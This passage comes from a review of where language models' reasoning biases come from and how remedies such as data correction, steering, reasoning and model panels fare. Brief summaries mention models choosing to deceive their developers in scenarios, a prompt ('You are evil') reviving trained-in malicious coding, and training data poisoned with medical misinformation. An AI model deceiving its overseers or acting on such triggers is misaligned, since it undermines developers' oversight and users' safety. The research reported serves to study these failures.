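| Change the tokeniser | A failure caused by tokens changes. Other errors remain. | The same number of tokens may cover more or less text. |
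| Compare before and after post-training | An error that post-training causes appears or grows. Other errors are there before. | The base model may have a bias that the test can't detect. |
| Use new items with controls | A memorised answer disappears on unfamiliar items. A general habit of reasoning remains. | The habit could be inherited or convergent. |
| Intervene on internal activity | Changing the part responsible changes the answer, whatever the original cause. | The result shows how the error happens, not why the model learned it. |

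Researchers have used several of these tests on failures described earlier. They found that the untrained network already gave more influence to the start and end of a text, and that switching off certain attention heads made models' answers less like people's. Researchers can also change the training objective in the same way as the design or tokeniser. For example, training models to fill in a missing name greatly reduced the reversal curse.

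In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared network designs by training three kinds of model on the same web text, in the same order and with the same tokeniser. One was a transformer, the standard attention-based design. The other two, Mamba and a modern recurrent network called RWKV, process text without attention. They trained each design six times. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the probabilities any two models gave to words in ordinary sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the designs differed.

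Switching between these designs would therefore probably not remove a mistake that comes from following common word patterns. But the models could still differ greatly on a few tricky questions, even with a high average correlation on ordinary sentences. The models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters (adjustable weights), and all predicted text from left to right.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, did the same for tokenisers. They trained 14 models with different tokenisers but the same design, the same mix of training text and matching starting weights. They then tested the models on simple questions with typing errors, unusual characters and other changes that alter the tokens but not the meaning. The models using TokenMonster and ByT5, which splits text into single bytes, handled these changes considerably better than those using standard tokenisers.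 Since the tokeniser was the only planned difference, this is good evidence that the choice of tokeniser causes some failures with altered spelling.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the models trained on different amounts of text. Each saw about 100 billion tokens, which was roughly 100 gigabytes for the ByT5 model but 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues did not test letter counting, but their ByT5 model gives each English letter its own token, so it is close to the kind of model needed to settle the dispute over "strawberry". With about a billion parameters, it may be too weak to count letters reliably even with that tokeniser.

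### Taking the mistake out of the corpus

Very few experiments have tested whether removing people's mistakes from the training text makes a language model less prone to the same errors. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed a classic reasoning bias, such as anchoring or belief bias, from a corpus and retrained a model to see whether the bias disappeared. The closest studies concern stereotypes, the behaviour of AI systems and choices between gambles.

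Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models on about 100 million words and tested how often they preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype. Removing all the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, clearly reduced the bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed the model's language skills just as much but reduced the bias less, so the smaller corpus can't explain the whole improvement.

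They also added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. This reduced bias far more than duplicating the same number of random sentences. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias only slightly, possibly because the rewrites introduced that model's own biases. The same problem could affect any attempt to replace human writing with supposedly clean synthetic text.

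These results are good evidence that prejudice in a corpus contributes to prejudice in a model, since the network design stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about reasoning errors, because a filter can detect many toxic sentences from their wording, but a bad argument may contain only ordinary words and true statements.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed most discussion of AI from one training corpus and repeated other documents to fill the space. They then gave the models scenarios about AI systems and asked them to choose between two actions, one of which was harmful, such as deceiving the developers. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on the filtered corpus. Adding invented documents about well-behaved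 AI systems to the ordinary corpus worked better, lowering the rate to 9%. The difference between that model and the one trained on ordinary text persisted after both had the same post-training.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a behaviour from text that describes it, which is one of the two ways an error can be inherited, although choosing the harmful action here isn't a human error. The reported margins of error cover different prompt wordings rather than repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with the random seed.

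In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny network without any human writing. They used a million sums like those needed to work out what a gamble is worth on average, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They then fitted a statistical formula to predict people's choices from the network's internal numbers for each gamble.

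The formula explained 71% of the variation in people's choices across a large set of gambles. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of such choices, explained 52%, and the same network explained 21% before training. The trained network also represented probabilities with a distortion similar to that in people's judgements. People and models could therefore plausibly develop similar attitudes to risk independently, as a convergent error.

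However, the network never chose a gamble itself. The formula was fitted to human choices, so information about people entered at that stage. Much of what the formula predicted may also have been sensible behaviour rather than bias. The most human-like distortions appeared only when the probabilities and amounts in the sums occurred as often as they do in English phrases and British bank payments. The result shows that such a pattern can develop without text about human choices, but chatbots could still have learned their attitudes to risk from people's writing.

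Experiments of this kind are rare partly because they take so much computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which is more than two years for a single chip. A proper test needs at least two corpora, a control for the amount of text removed, and several random seeds for each. Trhlik and colleagues needed only about 30 hours of chip time per run, compared with over 500 for BERT, an older model often used in such research, but they point out that models this small can't handle more demanding tests. Models small enough to retrain many times are often too weak to show the reasoning errors researchers want to study.

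### Belief bias as a test case

Research on belief bias shows what existing tests can rule out. Lampinen and colleagues ruled out recall by writing new arguments. The earlier study of instruction training used controls with invented words, such as "all zint are thade", which are neither believable nor unbelievable. These controls are imperfect because a tokeniser may split invented words into unfamiliar pieces. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same familiar words in believable and unbelievable conclusions, and still found the bias.

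The measure of this bias is 0 if believability makes no difference to a model's judgements of validity and 1 if it decides them completely. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 0.35 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.01 for Qwen3-14B, so the network's design doesn't make the bias unavoidable. The design could still contribute to the bias when a model answers immediately, since a model with a fixed number of layers may use a shortcut when it can't write out the steps.

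Inspecting an untrained network would add little, because the bias depends on learned knowledge. A network that has learned nothing about dogs and cats can't rate "some dogs are cats" as implausible. Comparisons before and after instruction training show that post-training can greatly change the bias's strength, and cross-tuning shows that its direction depends partly on the base model. Nobody has tested the bias in different designs trained on the same text, though Michaelov and colleagues' results give some reason to expect it would remain.

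Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured how much the internal patterns for "valid" and "plausible" overlap. Their similarity was 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Two control distinctions scored between −0.17 and 0.13 when compared with "valid". The bias tended to be stronger in models with more overlap.

The training text is therefore the most likely source of the bias, but none of these tests shows whether models copied people's bad arguments (an inherited error) or learned a useful shortcut (a convergent one). Two changes to the corpus could help distinguish them. The first would remove people's bad arguments and keep everything else, including the usual link between good arguments and true conclusions. If the bias faded, it was probably inherited. The second would keep the bad arguments but add enough sound arguments with false conclusions to make believability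 a poor guide to validity. A convergent bias should then fade, because the shortcut would no longer help the model predict the text. Researchers could start with small models trained on text about an invented world, where they would control every fact and argument, but the results might not carry over to models trained on the web.

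## Which remedies suit which cause?

A remedy has to act on the cause of a mistake. Removing a myth from the training text may stop a model from repeating it, but it won't reveal the letters that a tokeniser hides. The table lists what each remedy should fix and what it should leave unchanged.

| Remedy | Should fix | Should leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or rebalance the training data | Inherited errors and training-data artefacts | Structural failures and most convergent errors |
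| Change the examples or rewards in post-training | Errors that post-training adds or strengthens, such as deferring to a user's false claim | Failures caused by the tokeniser or network design |
| Change the objective or tokeniser | The reversal curse, some spelling failures | Myths and biases in the text |
| Give the model tools | Counting, calculation and missing facts | Poor judgement about when to use a tool or what to trust |
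| Prompt the model or let it reason longer | Mistakes in a first answer that the model is able to correct | Missing knowledge and firmly learned falsehoods |
| Steer internal activity | A bias with an identifiable internal pattern, whatever its origin | The training that produced the bias |

Changing the objective has worked well in small models, where training on filling in a missing name greatly reduced the reversal curse. Tools are reliable for tasks such as counting letters, if the model uses them. The other remedies have had more mixed results.

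### Correcting the training data

NYU Langone describes a study in which corrupting as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. A filter would have to catch almost all false text to prevent this, so adding corrections may be more practical. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from known influence operations and reports that even one published fact-check can move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it.

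Some researchers want to go further and "immunise" models. The idea comes from psychology, where exposing people to a weakened version of a misleading argument can help them resist it later. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) tried this with four small models in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They trained the models on 1,611 false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction, mixed with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers. On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40% to 53%, and the models rejected 76% of 200 new false claims, up from 46%.

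The researchers also varied the dose for one model, Mistral 7B. The table shows the results as percentages and includes scores on MMLU, a broad exam, to check whether the model lost knowledge.

| False claims in the training mix | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
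| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Protection also carried over to other subjects, though less strongly. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of scientific ones and 62% of political ones. But Raza and colleagues compared the immunised models with untrained ones, not with copies trained only on the true answers, so the false claims may not account for all of the benefit. They also don't establish how often an immunised model would reject something true.

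Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko proposed a different method in a 2026 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, but did not report a trial of it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* explains that developers would train a model on false health claims paired with an instruction to produce misinformation. The model should then link the false claims to that instruction and answer truthfully when the instruction is absent.

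Related experiments suggest that the method could work but would not remove the falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on documents clearly marked as false still made models more likely to believe them, even though the models could identify the documents as false when asked. The effect was small when the model was told to pretend that the claims were true, which is close to what van der Linden and Kyrychenko suggest. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behaviour, and even a prompt about writing secure code did so to some degree.

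### Changing post-training

Post-training is the natural place to correct errors it introduced, such as making models more ready to accept a user's false paragraph. Kanaan and colleagues showed that training on refusals of false notices can reduce harmful actions, while training only on legitimate requests increases them.

Post-training can also weaken biases that probably came from pretraining. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce stereotyping in people. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, trained models on the methods, or had models revise their own answers. Revision, with or without the training, worked best across three models, with average bias as low as 2% and 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. The study tested social stereotypes, so the methods may not work on anchoring or framing. Both teams changed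 the examples that models learned from, not the ratings that serve as rewards.

### Does reasoning protect against bias?

Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed belief bias in one of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, but it has helped less with medical decisions. The main test for bias in those decisions is BiasMedQA, which adds misleading remarks to questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, which introduced BiasMedQA, found that these remarks lowered models' accuracy by 10% to 26% and that three prompting strategies recovered only part of the loss.

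*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* used the same test to compare Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with versions of each that reason before answering. The test has 1,273 patient cases and covers seven biases, including recency bias (giving too much weight to a recent case) and frequency bias (favouring a diagnosis because it has come up often). Each model received a plain prompt, one telling it to avoid cognitive bias, and one with examples of biased answers.

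The reasoning versions were much more accurate overall, with odds ratios of 4.0 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen. A ratio of 4.0 would raise a model from 60% correct to 86%. But reasoning did not consistently prevent bias in either model, and it made Llama more vulnerable to several biases, including frequency bias (0.6) and recency bias (0.5). Llama's reasoning version may still have been more accurate on those cases, because its overall advantage was so large.

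The prompts helped more. For Llama, the odds ratio for a biased answer was 0.6 with the instruction to avoid bias and 0.1 with the examples. If half of its answers had been biased at first, the share would fall to about 38% and 9%. For Qwen, the ratios were 0.6 and 0.25. Examples may work better because they show the model what a misleading remark looks like, while a general instruction does not.

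Other results are mixed. A research summary on the website JoVE describes a study with ten medical scenarios in which reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also kept their biases. However, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. The results may differ because reasoning helps when the steps expose the mistake, as they do in a logical argument. A remark about a recent patient looks like evidence, so a model can reason carefully from it and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

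Reasoning models can also have biases opposite to people's. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models with increasing amounts of reasoning. Anchoring ran in the human direction, but four of the other five biases were reversed in every model, most clearly framing. The paper suggests heavy training on people's preferences as one possible cause, but didn't test this. An audit that checked only for human-like biases would miss the reversed ones.

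### Steering internal activity

*Steering* changes a trained model's internal activity while it answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, compared it with prompting on four families of bias:

- *judgement* biases, such as anchoring
- *information* biases, such as preferring whichever of two products comes first
- *social* biases, such as filling gaps in a story with stereotypes
- *response* biases, such as choosing the first option in a survey.

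Each item had a control version. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed biases of all four types. For example, they chose the first survey option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

An instruction to avoid bias raised scores by 40.5 points for response biases and 5.9 for social biases, barely changed them for information biases, and lowered them by 4.4 for judgement biases. The gain on response biases is a little hard to interpret, because a model gets full marks for choosing the first option half the time, which is still more often than chance.

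For steering, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were almost identical, except that one encouraged a bias and the other discouraged it. They averaged the model's internal activity for each type and took the difference, v. While the model answered new questions, they changed its activity h in one layer to

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. At the best settings, steering reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost about one point or less when steered against social or response biases, but 10.8 points for information biases and 19.0 for judgement biases.

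The control experiments weaken the case for steering. Random directions reduced bias almost as much as v did, and steering against one family of bias worked nearly as well on the others. Huang and colleagues infer that each direction captures something many biases share. But much of the improvement could also come from disturbing the model in a way that makes any systematic answer less likely, which would fit Qwen's large losses. The team also tried 93 combinations of strength and layer using 100 examples per family, so the best results may look better than they would on new questions.

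### Is a less biased model a better decision maker?

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026), Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi question whether developers should remove cognitive biases. They share the common view that stereotypes should be reduced, but give three reasons to treat mental shortcuts differently. First, many shortcuts work well in the situations where people use them. Second, removing a shortcut doesn't make a model neutral, because someone still has to decide what the right answer is. If a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians, for example, neither staying on course nor swerving and hitting one is neutral. Third, a shortcut that helps in one situation or for one group may do harm in another, so nobody can draw up a single list of biases to keep.

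Test results support the paper's title, though for a different reason, because bias and decision quality can change independently. On BiasMedQA, the reasoning models became much more accurate without becoming reliably less biased. Steering reduced Qwen's bias but made it much worse at other tasks.

The argument is less convincing for some individual biases. Dentella and colleagues defend the framing effect partly by noting that a doctor may describe a treatment positively to support a patient. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't justify giving different medical advice when only the wording changes, as GPT-4 did on lung-cancer surgery. Base-rate neglect is also hard to defend in a calculation with a known answer.

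Their argument applies best to moral choices. People disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, so reducing omission bias means taking a side. But few moral views would justify a preference for the word "no". A developer can therefore judge a remedy by whether it improves decisions on an independent measure, such as correct diagnoses, and should be more cautious where no such measure exists.

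### Models that stand in for people

A model that simulates people for research needs to reproduce their biases instead. A company testing two descriptions of an insurance policy wants to know which one customers would choose, even if the framing causes their preference. A model without the framing bias would predict no difference, and one with the reverse bias would pick the wrong description.

To simulate people well, a model must reproduce human biases at the right size and with the right variation from person to person. The simulated survey respondents described earlier fell short on both counts. One possible solution is to use the base version of a model for simulation and the post-trained version as the assistant. Base models may be better suited to simulation because they gave more varied answers than post-trained ones when they stood in for human annotators.

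### What human reviewers will miss

People have built safeguards against their own mistakes, and United Nations University gives the examples of marking the site of an operation and double-entry bookkeeping. It also notes that people tend to make mistakes at the limits of what they know, and often realise that they are struggling. Reviewers of human work can therefore concentrate on the difficult parts. If a model solves a hard logic puzzle but fails the easy version, reviewers also need to check a random sample of its answers to easy questions.

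Errors that people share with models are a different problem, because the reviewer may find the wrong answer convincing. Someone prone to belief bias may approve an invalid argument for the same reason that the model accepted it. The risk is greater if the model adopts the user's mistake. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients with a wrong self-diagnosis. Across six models, 47% to 81% of errors matched the patient's belief, compared with 33% expected by chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7 to 9 percentage points of accuracy in these consultations, and ChatGPT-3.5 lost 39.

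United Nations University suggests either making AI errors more human-like, so that existing safeguards catch them, or building new checks for AI. The drawback of the first is that the more human-like an error is, the more likely reviewers are to make it themselves. A calculation or a reliable outside source is a better check on such errors than a second opinion.

### Can one model check another?

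Using a second model as the reviewer works only if the two tend to make different mistakes, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it shared them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

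Taking a vote among models doesn't fix the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

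Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence such a vote provides. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models count as nine votes if the correlation r is 0, and as one vote if r is 1. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voting would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these mistakes may be defensible, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and many of the items divided them. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure, so a panel of models is also a poor substitute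 for the variety of opinion among people.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By Kohli's formula, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer was wrong.

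Choosing a different type of checker helps somewhat. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective votes, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set of questions, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

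Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose checkers in advance. They estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' texts together. Pairs that wrote more differently were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten other tests. The correlation was weak (−0.22) but had the same sign on all ten.

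Even a well-chosen panel of models can agree on something false. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore tests a system that estimates when a panel's approval is risky and checks those cases against outside sources. The sources can also be wrong, but this check doesn't depend on the models making different mistakes.
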